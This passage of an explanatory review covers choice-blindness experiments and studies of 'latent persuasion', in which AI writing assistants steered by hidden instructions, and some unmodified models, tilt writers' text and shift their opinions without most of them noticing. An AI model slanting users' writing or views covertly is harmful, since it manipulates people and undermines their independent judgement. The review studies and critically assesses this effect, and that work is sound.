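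A few minutes later, participants rated the same four statements again on paper, mixed in with others. They did so once more about a week after the first session.

As in the earlier studies, people accepted about half of the altered answers, 51.6% in the first experiment and 49.6% in the second. When they rated those questions again minutes later, most of their new ratings were on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original answers. After a week, a little under half still were.

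| Ratings on the opposite side from the original answer | Accepted trials | Corrected trials | All altered answers | Unaltered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, minutes later | 73% | 10% | 43% | 11% |
| First experiment, a week later | 41% | 10% | 26% | 12% |
| Second experiment, minutes later | 67% | 6% | 36% | 13% |
| Second experiment, a week later | 47% | 8% | 27% | 17% |

(The "all altered answers" column combines the accepted and corrected trials in proportion to their numbers.)

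Participants' views were fairly stable on questions where their answers had not been altered, moving on average by only about a millimetre on the 100 mm scale. When participants accepted a false answer as their own, their views moved much further towards it. With both experiments combined, the average shift minutes later was about 20 mm for people who had only acknowledged the false answer and about 30 mm for those who had argued for it. A week later, the shifts were about 10 mm and 20 mm.

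### How much of the change the swap caused

The figures for accepted trials exaggerate the effect because participants themselves determined which alterations were accepted and which were corrected. They were more likely to accept an alteration when they had been less confident of their original answer and, in the second experiment, also when that answer had been milder. A mild answer is close to the midpoint, so a small change can move it to the other side. Some of these participants might have changed sides even if their answers had not been altered.

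The software chose at random which answers to alter, so the fair comparison is between all altered answers, including corrected ones, and all unaltered ones. By that measure, the alteration moved ratings by 12.8 mm in the first experiment and 12.1 mm in the second. After a week, the difference had shrunk to about 5 mm and 7 mm. Altered answers were still more likely than unaltered ones to be on the opposite side, by 14 percentage points in the first experiment and 10 in the second.

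That is a modest effect, but it came from a single exposure to a false answer, and participants then spent a week among their usual friends and news sources. Strandberg and colleagues compare their results with a study in which doorstep conversations of about ten minutes shifted attitudes towards transgender people by around 10 points out of 100. The comparison makes the swap look more effective than it was, because the figure they use for it, 10 to 20 mm, comes only from trials on which people had accepted the false answer.

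It is also unclear how far the later ratings measure attitudes. People who remember seeing their mark at 20 may put it near 20 again to be consistent or to avoid having to think. This is a bigger concern for the ratings taken minutes later than for those taken after a week, when few people are likely to remember exactly where the mark was. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone acted differently, and they didn't follow participants for more than a week.

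Evidence from studies of faces is mixed. Johansson et al. (2013) had people rate faces before and after a choice-blindness task, and the second time people gave much higher ratings to the faces they had wrongly accepted as their choice. Another team found a similar change in the short term, but it had disappeared a week later. The effect may last longer with political statements because people can find arguments for them, or the two kinds of experiment may differ in other ways.

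The headline result overstates the evidence that arguing adds to the effect. The extra shift of about 10 mm appears only when the analysis is limited to trials where people accepted the altered answer. People who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the alterations, by about ten percentage points, and those who made corrections probably held firmer views. The remaining accepted trials would then come from people who were easier to sway, and their ratings would shift further even if arguing had no effect.

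A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain the whole difference. If all the extra corrections came from trials that would otherwise have produced no shift, removing those trials would raise the average shift minutes later from about 20 mm to about 24 mm, still well short of 30 mm. But when the researchers compared the two groups on all altered answers, arguing added only about 3 mm in each experiment, and the uncertainty was too large to rule out zero. Explaining an altered answer seems to lead some people to reject it and others to grow more attached to it, and these effects partly cancel out.

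If producing arguments changes minds, we might expect people who talk for longer to change more. In the second experiment, explanations lasted from 36 seconds to over four minutes, but on accepted trials their length had no detectable relation to the shift. On corrected trials, people who took longer moved further towards the false answer. Strandberg and colleagues think that these people had often begun to defend the altered answer before correcting it. They may be right, but people with unsettled views would also take longer to object, and their ratings would be easier to move.

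### Self-perception or dissonance

Bem's self-perception theory is one of psychologists' two main theories of how people can change their own attitudes without anyone persuading them. According to this theory, people treat the answer on the form as evidence of what they think, and hearing themselves give reasons for that answer gives them more evidence.

The other theory is cognitive dissonance. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort when they hold inconsistent thoughts or act against their attitudes, and that they change something to relieve it. A participant who favours a tax but sees a form that records them as opposing it could do this by correcting the form or by coming to oppose the tax.

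Dissonance theory and self-perception theory both predict that people who accept an altered answer will move towards it. Dissonance theory also predicts that they will feel discomfort before they move, and it requires them to register the conflict in some way. Self-perception theory requires no discomfort, but people must believe that the answer was theirs, and the effect should be strongest when they have little other evidence of what they think.

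Strandberg prefers self-perception, mainly because hundreds of interviews gave no sign that people felt uncomfortable when they accepted altered answers. This is weak evidence, because people in dissonance experiments don't report the process either. When Nisbett and Wilson asked Philip Zimbardo, a leading dissonance researcher, about the participants he had questioned, he couldn't remember any who had described anything like it. The wider pupils in the Tübingen study and the lower confidence on the Argentine website suggest that some people register a mismatch they don't mention, though surprise or doubt needn't be unpleasant.

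The size of the shift fits self-perception better. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that participants have two conflicting pieces of evidence about their past attitude, a memory of their original answer and the altered answer they saw. If they weigh both equally, their new rating should fall about halfway between them. The original answers averaged about 25 mm from the midpoint, and the software put the altered ones about as far away on the other side. The expected shift is therefore about 25 mm, or a little less on accepted trials if those started from milder answers. The average shifts minutes later were about 20 and 30 mm.

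In the first experiment, participants who had been unsure of their original answers accepted more alterations, but initial confidence didn't predict how far ratings shifted. This fits less well with the idea that people rely on the form when their inner evidence is weak, which implies that the unsure participants should have shifted further.

The theories may also overlook the experimenter's influence. Participants who explained an altered answer committed themselves to it in front of someone, and people often try to stay consistent with what they have said in public. This would explain why the length of the explanation made no difference, since a short statement commits a person as much as a long one. Researchers could test this by having some participants give their reasons in private.

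### Ignorance of one's own mind, or a change of mind

Philosophers disagree about what confabulated reasons show about self-knowledge. Peter Carruthers is generally sceptical of self-knowledge. In the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), he argues that people interpret their own thoughts much as they interpret other people's. They have some extra evidence, such as inner speech and mental images, but no more direct access to what they think. On this account, choice blindness occurs when people interpret their own thoughts using false information that someone has given them.

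Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2021) distinguish two readings of the experiments. On the "choice error" reading, the woman who argued against the tax on the rich still supported it and was wrong about her own choice. On the "choice change" reading, she had come to oppose the tax by the time she gave her reasons, so she was right about her view but didn't realise it had changed. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett prefer the second reading. According to a blog post on Imperfect Cognitions (2020) summarising their paper, a change of choice threatens a different part of our self-image. If a trick with a form can reverse our choices within minutes, we may know our own minds well enough at any given moment, but we are less stable and coherent than we thought.

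The later ratings can help to decide between these readings, though they don't support the same one on every trial. On about 70% of accepted trials, participants gave a rating on the new side a few minutes later, when they could no longer see the altered form, as would be expected if they had changed their choice. On the remaining 30% or so, they had stayed on their original side or returned to it, which makes an error more likely. By the end of the week, more than half of the ratings on accepted trials were on the original side, so many of the changes, if they were changes, didn't last.

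The woman's arguments can't explain her original answer, but they may be why she opposes the tax now, or why she still opposes it next week. Strandberg mentions a related theory, which the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki calls mindshaping, that we interpret ourselves mainly to prepare how we will act towards other people, and only secondarily to describe our past. Confabulation would then be partly a way of making up one's mind. The experiments fit this idea but give it little independent support, because people who merely acknowledged the altered answer also moved towards it. Whether a view acquired in this way is really the person's own depends on what makes an endorsement manufactured.

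Another reply to the sceptics is that they expect introspection to reveal things it was never meant to reveal. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) returns to the stockings and argues that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs and chose the last one without knowing that its position made it more appealing. This is a reasonable defence of the shoppers, but it helps less with the altered forms, because those participants were wrong about which answer they had given as well as what had caused it. But the article also objects to equating introspection with looking back on a past decision, and choice-blindness experiments rely on looking back.

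### Guided interviews

Nisbett and Wilson said their studies didn't prove that people could *never* observe their own decisions. Nobody had coached their participants to do it. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tried such coaching with the original choice-blindness task in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*. Thirty students each faced three swaps. After two of them, the experimenter followed the usual procedure and asked why the student had chosen the photograph they had in fact rejected. After the other swap, the photograph stayed face down while the experimenter interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes.

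The interviewer never asked "why", on the theory that the question invites justifications. She took the student back to the moment of choosing and asked what they had looked at first, what had happened next and how they had known they had decided. Whenever the student began to generalise or explain, she brought them back to that moment. She didn't suggest anything about the faces. The student turned over the photograph only at the end.

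Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after a guided interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without one, even though those interviewed had gone much longer without seeing the photograph. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that the memory was there all along, but that people in the usual procedure don't try to retrieve it because they just comment on the picture in front of them.

The experiment was small, and the interviewer knew which photographs were wrong. The 80% also includes swaps that students reported only later, in some cases after the researchers had explained the trick. Students objected as soon as they turned over the photograph in 8 of 25 cases (32%) with an interview and 5 of 48 (10%) without one, which is still a large difference.

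The researchers' further claim, that the interviews gave students reliable access to how they had decided, is harder to accept. A student who notices that the photograph is wrong has remembered which face they chose, but could still be mistaken about why they preferred it, just as the shoppers knew which stockings they had picked but were mistaken about why. To test the claim, researchers would have to secretly influence the choice itself, as the position of the stockings did, and see whether a guided interview helps people notice the influence.

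For moral and political opinions, though, remembering the original answer would already help considerably. Someone who clearly recalls deciding that the rich should pay more tax is less likely to accept a form on which they oppose it. It is uncertain whether the same interview would work as well for these opinions, because the experiment used only faces and a person recalling a political answer may have no image to return to.

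## Latent persuasion: writing with an AI that favours one side

Choice-blindness experiments rely on secretly altering what a person has already said. An AI writing assistant can influence the person earlier, while they are still working out what to say. Many e-mail programs and word processors now have such an assistant, which suggests the next few words or sentences for the writer to accept, edit or ignore. Researchers call this co-writing. An opinionated model is a language model that someone has set up to favour one side of an issue. If the suggestions come from such a model, the writer will repeatedly see that side's arguments offered as continuations of their own sentences.

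In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) gave the name "latent persuasion" to the change in a writer's attitude that may result when a writing tool makes some opinions easier to express than others.

In ordinary persuasion, somebody decides what an audience should think and writes a message to persuade them. The audience can usually recognise it as a message and ask who sent it. Someone writing with an AI is composing their own message, and a suggested sentence that sways them may end up in it under their name. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model can favour one side as a result of the text it learned from. The side may vary with the product or the user.

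Latent persuasion is closer to a nudge, which changes what people do by making one choice more convenient, for example by listing it first. Accepting a suggestion is also easier than writing a sentence. But a nudge normally acts on behaviour, and people can see how the options are arranged if they look. A slanted suggestion looks like any other helpful sentence, and the slant becomes visible only when writers compare many suggestions, which few have reason to do.

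### The first experiment

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply, in at least five sentences, to a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. They chose the topic because people's views on it were mixed but not too entrenched. They randomly assigned 507 participants to write unaided, 508 to write with an assistant that generated arguments that social media is good, and 491 with one that generated arguments that it is bad.

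The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Whenever a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the program sent their text to the model, and a suggestion soon began to appear in grey, letter by letter. Writers could accept it word by word with the tab key or ask for another.

To steer the model, the program added an instruction before the writer's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. The model still followed writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers had the program insert a second instruction just before the writer's last sentence, asking for one more sentence on the intended side. Writers saw neither instruction. Independent raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, as did 62% of its endings for sentences the writer had begun.

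A separate group of 500 people judged the posts themselves. In posts written unaided, 38% of sentences argued that social media is bad and 28% that it is good. Jakesch and colleagues report that writers with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue the side the assistant favoured. This figure comes from a logistic regression, which normally compares odds, so it probably means that the odds doubled. In that case, an assistant that favoured social media would have raised the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%.

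Participants then answered a survey that asked, among other things, whether social media is good for society. Of those whose assistant had favoured social media, 45% said yes, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. On a numerical scale, the two groups' answers differed by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The assistant that criticised social media moved answers the other way by 0.19. These effects are small by the usual conventions, and less than half the size of the effect on what participants wrote in their posts, which was about 0.5. The ten-point gap is a difference between groups, so we can't tell which of the 45% would have answered differently without the assistant.

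### What the writers noticed

Few participants noticed the slant. More than half of those whose view the assistant opposed still agreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", and 30% disagreed, compared with 10% of those whose view it shared. Most participants thought the assistant was knowledgeable, and only 15% of those it opposed said otherwise. About a third of the participants whose view it shared said it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about a fifth of those whose view it opposed.

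These answers are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem. The question about balance covered two things at once, and a person could find each suggestion reasonable without considering whether the set was balanced. Many of the people who denied any influence may also have been right, since an average shift of this size could occur even if most writers had not shifted at all.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers didn't ask participants for their opinion before they wrote, because stating an opinion might have committed people to it. They asked at the end what participants had thought beforehand, and the answers also leaned towards the side the assistant had favoured, by 14% of a standard deviation. Participants may have misremembered, like the students in the 1973 experiment who came to oppose busing and recalled having opposed it all along. The groups may instead have differed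 slightly from the start, in which case the assistant caused less of the difference in the survey. Faulty memory seems likelier, because with about 500 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The researchers also had to use these recollections to sort writers into those who agreed with the assistant and those who didn't, so comparisons between them are rough.

### The 2026 experiments

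In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and four colleagues published two further experiments in *Science Advances*, the second of which included the missing measurement. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives the fullest news account.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on the use of standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model set up to favour the tests. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the purpose.

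Writers with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side than unaided writers on a scale from 1 to 5, or about an eighth of the scale's length. Altering people's answers in the Lund experiments had a similar immediate effect, moving ratings by 12 to 13 mm on a 100 mm line, although a five-step scale and a continuous line aren't strictly comparable. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant.

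About 30% of the participants with the assistant accepted none of its words. Dolan writes that the shift occurred even among them, but Williams-Ceci's statement to him is more cautious. She said that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, which may only mean that the average includes them. If they hadn't moved at all, the other 70% would have had to move by 0.6 or 0.7 points to produce the average shift, which is possible. In the 2023 experiment, people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant, so those who accept nothing probably start out further from its side. Comparing them with the unaided group may therefore understate any shift.

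In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who was asked whether the death penalty should be illegal and typed "In my view". The assistant continued that it should be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

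Participants with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while unaided writers didn't. This addresses the worry that the groups had differed from the start. It also extends the finding from social media, on which many people are undecided, to the death penalty, on which more people presumably have a settled view. As in 2023, most people didn't notice. According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and Dolan reports that most participants completely rejected the idea that it had influenced them.

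### Warnings

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the slant before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, though telling people about the slant should help if they are swayed because they don't notice it. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci had expected the warning to work because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation.

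How much this shows depends on what the warning said. Naaman says it told people the AI would be biased, while Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A notice that general gives the writer little to act on. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a study of commercial writing assistants, tested more specific notices, such as one saying that AI tends to make the writer's political opinion seem more extreme. People edited the AI's text no more often with these notices than without one. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* likewise found that policy messages were about equally persuasive whether or not the label named an AI as the author.

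One kind of warning has worked, but only partly and in a different setting. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held with a version of ChatGPT that openly tried to correct it. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The stronger version of this message reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%, and people who read it argued back more. A notice that didn't say which side the bias favoured had less effect, so a warning seems to need to tell people whom the bias works against.

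Arguing back may also be harder for someone writing with an AI than for someone debating a chatbot, because the writer is trying to finish a sentence and mainly has to decide whether the suggestion fits. And people can notice a bias without resisting it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans consulted chatbots that were liberal, conservative or neutral. Many moved towards a slanted chatbot's side even when it was not their party's. Of those given a slanted chatbot, 54% recognised the bias, but they were not detectably less affected than those who didn't. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from noticing, and the people who noticed may have differed from the rest in other ways.

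The debriefing's failure is less surprising. By then, the writer had spent several minutes considering reasons for one side, and those reasons don't become bad when the writer learns that their source was slanted. A careful person would look for the other side's reasons, but writers had no time to do that before the survey question a moment later.

### Information, social pressure or one's own behaviour

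Jakesch and colleagues discuss three ways in which an assistant could change its user's attitude. The simplest is by supplying information. For example, it might mention a benefit of social media that the writer hadn't thought of and finds convincing. They doubt that this explains everything, because arguments should convince people gradually, whereas the posts differed between groups from the first sentence and by about the same amount throughout.

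That is weak evidence against the information route. The assistant could offer an argument as soon as the writer first paused. The posts also record what people wrote with its help, which may have gone further than what they believed. The researchers point out that writers were mostly unaware of the influence, but people can find an argument convincing without realising that someone selected it.

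Research on chatbots that openly try to persuade also suggests that information matters. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. A 24-word suggestion can hold only a claim or two, but a writer who pauses often will see many suggestions.

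The second possible explanation, social pressure, has the least evidence of the three. People adjust their opinions to meet the expectations of others, and they sometimes treat computers as if they were people. Jakesch and colleagues see some support for this explanation because participants attributed expertise to the assistant. But people usually defer to experts because they think the experts are right, which is closer to the information route than to a wish for approval. The experiment also presented the assistant as a tool with no personality, and nothing in participants' comments suggested that they felt obliged to go along with it.

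The remaining explanation is that writers are influenced by their own behaviour. The assistant interrupts their thinking and gets them to consider a suggestion. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) found from interviews and writing logs that judging suggestions had become a central part of the work. Writers often then put the suggestion into their own text. After writing that social media brings people together, they may infer that they believe it, as self-perception theory predicts, or they may change their attitude to match the text because the mismatch is uncomfortable, as dissonance theory predicts. Williams-Ceci adds a third mechanism, biased scanning, in which writing about one side's arguments makes them come to mind more easily when writers give their opinion in the survey.

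Biased scanning can happen even when the writer accepts no suggestions, because someone who reads a suggestion, rejects it and writes a reply to it has still spent time on that side's case. If people who accepted no suggestions shifted their views, they can't have inferred their attitude from accepted sentences, though the suggestions may still have influenced the sentences they wrote themselves. Jakesch and colleagues found a strong influence on writers who accepted many suggestions, and treat this as evidence for the behavioural route. But people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its suggestions, so acceptance may partly reflect prior agreement.

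### What the static list rules out

Williams-Ceci and colleagues had one group read a list of arguments before writing about standardised tests, to separate the effect of information from the effect of co-writing. The assistant shifted people's views more than the list did, so seeing the arguments can't be the whole explanation. The researchers are therefore justified in concluding that co-writing adds to the effect.

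It is less clear what writing with the assistant adds. People may skim a list of arguments before writing an essay, but a suggestion that appears at the cursor just when they are stuck is hard to overlook. The assistant also responds to what the person has written, so its arguments may be more relevant to them. Both differences could make the same information more effective, even if self-perception and dissonance play no part.

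Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with a chatbot were more persuasive than a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model, by 41% for one model and 52% for another. The people in those conversations weren't putting the AI's arguments into essays of their own, so an interactive source can persuade more than a fixed text even without that step. Interactivity may also explain the assistant's advantage over the list.

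The list also doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of information, because the people who read it then wrote an essay and could use its arguments. Any effect it had may have come partly from their own writing. A better test would show each person in a comparison group the same suggestions a co-writer had seen, at similar pauses, but with no way to insert them. If their opinions shifted as much as the co-writers' did, accepting suggestions would not matter much.

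An effect of this size doesn't depend on co-writing either. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health questions. When a summary at the top or in the middle of the page stressed benefits or harms, attitudes moved in that direction by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. This was slightly more than the assistant's effect in the social media experiment, though the comparison is loose because the topics were different. Unlike a reader of search results, who ends up with only an opinion, a co-writer also has a text in their own name that argues for it. An observer would ordinarily take that text as a further sign of what the co-writer thinks.

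### Ordinary assistants

Researchers deliberately gave all these writing assistants a slant. Jakesch and colleagues say they wanted a strong one to explore what such a tool could do, and that most commercial products would be less one-sided. Without their second hidden instruction, the model tended to follow writers who argued firmly for the other side. The experiments are good evidence of what a company or political campaign could do if it wanted to, but weaker evidence about products that nobody has deliberately slanted.

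Ordinary models do favour one side on some topics, however. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the author's meaning. The models tilted the posts anyway, and models from different companies mostly tilted them the same way, for instance towards gun control and against atheism. Gemma 3, one of Google's smaller models, shifted posts towards "in favour" on every topic in one set except atheism. The main analysis excluded rewrites that switched sides, on the grounds that an author would be unlikely to post them. Tsirtsis and colleagues scored the text with software and didn't test whether any author's attitude had changed.

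In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) measured attitudes, but in readers rather than writers. They gave 1,912 Americans summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. People who read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries gave slightly more liberal opinions on related issues than people who read Wikipedia's. The difference was 0.1 points on a five-point scale, or 0.14 standard deviations, half the effect of summaries the researchers had deliberately given a liberal framing. It was too small to detect reliably among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately.

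Röttger and colleagues used ordinary versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT to write paragraphs expressing people's political opinions. The writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and readers judged the AI versions to come from people whose opinions were 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. This distortion exaggerates whichever way each writer already leans, so it wouldn't move a population towards one side. The 4.5-point difference is also in how the writers looked to other people, rather than in the writers' own opinions.

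Together, these studies make it plausible that an ordinary assistant shifts its users' attitudes a little, but none of them tested this. A direct test would measure people's attitudes before and after they used an unmodified assistant. It would need many participants, since the effect is likely to be smaller than those of the slanted assistants. A small effect could still matter because, as Jakesch and colleagues point out, people use such tools repeatedly and millions of them use the same model.

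### Paid writers and guessing the purpose

Jakesch and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid them $1.50 for about six minutes' work. Some probably accepted suggestions just to finish, since the assistant had more effect on the posts of people who wrote for less than 160 seconds. But overall, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The posts of people who spent four to six minutes still leaned towards the assistant's side, by about half as much as those of the fastest writers.

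Laziness also explains the posts better than it explains the survey, where one answer takes as little effort as another. The payment may matter in a different way, since these writers had nothing at stake. Someone posting under their own name to people they know might reject a sentence they don't quite believe, or might post it and then feel more bound by it, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

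Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered to please them. When Jakesch and colleagues asked what the study was about, most people said it concerned opinions on social media or the use of writing assistants, and about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. If 14% of the writers with the favourable assistant had guessed the purpose and all of them had said yes to please the researchers, the share saying yes would have risen by about nine points, nearly the whole difference. But they would also have had to notice which side the assistant favoured, and few participants noticed that it favoured one.

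The warnings in the second 2026 experiment also count against this explanation. Telling people that the assistant is biased strongly hints at the purpose of the study, and participants who wanted to please the researcher would most obviously do so by resisting the assistant's influence. But the people who were warned shifted as much as the others.

### How long it lasts

Participants in the 2023 experiment took the survey in the same session as the writing task, and the 2026 experiments also measured only short-term effects. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had collected opinions weeks earlier, which shows what people thought beforehand but not whether they later returned to those views. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their study was probably temporary.

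Experiments with persuasive chatbots have followed people for longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's effect on moral judgments lasted at least two weeks, but the study had only about 50 participants and its result was barely statistically significant. In the much larger British study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) contacted people again five to ten months after a conversation of about 15 minutes. The effect had fallen from 12.9 points out of 100 to 1.9.

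The effect of co-writing might fade faster than this, because a few short suggestions contain less information than a long conversation, or it might last longer if people remember making the argument themselves. The Lund experiments gave weak evidence that arguing for an altered answer increased its effect a week later. A person who writes with the same assistant every day would encounter its slant again long before the effect of one session had faded. Neither team of co-writing researchers has tested whether the effects of repeated sessions add up.

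## Writers' sense of control over AI-assisted text

Most co-writers in the experiments didn't think the AI assistant had influenced them, perhaps partly because they could turn down any suggestion. People who have approved each sentence tend to treat the text as their own, even if the assistant supplied the ideas.

Bhat and three co-authors studied how this happens by asking 19 people to write about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that favoured one side. Immediately afterwards, each person watched a replay of their session, and an interviewer paused it to ask what they had been thinking when a suggestion appeared. The team also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 social media experiment.

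### From a pause to a paragraph

People who write unaided usually pause to search their memory for something to say. With the assistant, the interviews suggest a different sequence:

1. The writer pauses, and within a second or two a suggestion appears, often before they have finished forming their own idea.
2. They read it, because text at the cursor is hard to ignore. One participant, a trained writer, took to typing fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.
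3. They consider whether they agree with it, and stop asking themselves what they think about the subject.
4. If they accept it, they adapt it and add examples from their own experience.

Some participants accepted sentences that merely didn't contradict what they had planned to say. One had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Two said that after a few sentences they trusted the assistant enough to press the tab key before reading the whole suggestion.

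Participants' edits often left the main idea in place. One person deleted "overall" from the claim that social media is, overall, good for society because they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the harms, but they kept the rest. Even when participants rejected a suggestion, it could still determine what they wrote about. Two who disliked the assistant's suggestions wrote rebuttals to them.

Bhat's team calls this *reactive writing*, in which people find ideas by responding to outside content instead of generating their own. The logs fit this description, since people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than unaided writers. They had suggestions on screen for about 110 seconds per session, while the unaided writers' pauses would have triggered only 72 seconds of suggestions. People with the assistant probably spent most of that extra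 time reading and judging suggestions.

The interviews are weaker evidence about why people accepted a suggestion. A replay can remind writers what they did, but their explanations may still be plausible guesses, like those of the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings.

### How far the suggestions set the topics

The team sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as addiction and loneliness. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the writer's essay covered it by 3.97. If a fifth of writers would have covered a topic anyway, that would raise the share to about half. When the team counted only the words that writers typed themselves, the odds were still multiplied by 1.65, which would raise the share from a fifth to about 29%. Each suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic in the essay, roughly two of them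 typed by the writer.

These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever people had typed. A person already writing about loneliness would tend to get suggestions about loneliness. Bhat's team accepts that the analysis is not strictly causal.

Random assignment of assistants gives better evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in its users' essays. But this comparison includes sentences that people accepted from the assistant, so it is unclear how much the assistant changed what they went on to write in their own words.

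### Why the power to edit feels like authorship

Participants explained their sense of control by pointing to what they could have done. "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back," said one, who also acknowledged moving away from their original neutral stance. Another argued that the suggestions had not influenced them, because they had rejected some.

Rejecting suggestions is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because writers control which suggestions they keep but not which ones they see. Suppose an assistant offers ten criticisms of social media and the writer rejects six. The writer has decided freely on all ten, but the essay still gains four criticisms and no points in favour. To recognise this influence, the writer would have to compare the essay with the one they would have written alone, which doesn't exist.

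Editing also gives people a real part in the text. According to *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), people are more likely to feel that something is theirs if they intentionally shaped it. A writer who shortens a suggestion and adds a story about a friend has shaped the text in this way. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites research in which people felt less ownership of a text the less of it they had written. The sense of authorship therefore partly reflects what people contributed, but it is a poor guide to where the ideas came from.

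Understanding how an AI assistant works may not help writers much. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an assistant that sometimes suggested sentences containing deliberate spelling or grammar mistakes. Half first watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. Those who saw the longer video found the assistant easier to use, but they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters and handed in letters with more errors.

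The result is tentative, because the study was small and an eight-person pilot had pointed the other way. But all the participants noticed mistakes in the suggestions, and some mistakes still seem to have reached the finished letters. If people let through errors of a kind they know about, being free to edit probably won't protect them well from a slant they haven't noticed. Rismani and colleagues also concluded from their interviews that people's sense of control may depend more on what the tool lets them do than on what they know about it.

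### Preferring the AI's version

Röttger and colleagues tested whether people would choose an AI's account of their opinion over one they wrote themselves. Across three experiments, 2,939 British writers gave their views on political propositions. In the main experiment, 1,501 of them rated their agreement with each proposition, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model then wrote a version from the rating, the reasons or the full paragraph, and the writers edited it until they felt it reflected their opinion.

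Finally, the writers chose which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone. They preferred the AI-assisted one in 63% of cases and their own in 15.7%. Convenience can't easily explain this preference, since they had already written their own paragraph.

In two of the experiments, 11,091 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that an AI had written any of them. AI assistance made writers seem more extreme, more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more optimistic (by 9.6 points). Readers also found the AI-assisted paragraphs much more informative and thought their writers were better educated and better paid. These differences were smaller, but still present, when the AI had reworked a full paragraph.

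Röttger and colleagues call the differences distortions, which assumes that the writer's own paragraph is the right standard. But a writer might fail to convey a firm opinion, and the AI's version would then be more faithful to it. The researchers checked this by comparing readers' impressions with what writers had said about themselves. Overall, AI assistance made the impressions less accurate.

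Writers minded only some of the changes. Asked to rate how acceptable they would find various effects from 0 to 100, they gave an average of 80.8 to seeming clearer, 72.5 to seeming more informative, and 35 to seeming more politically extreme. They also generally disliked the idea of an AI changing how their emotions or social background came across.

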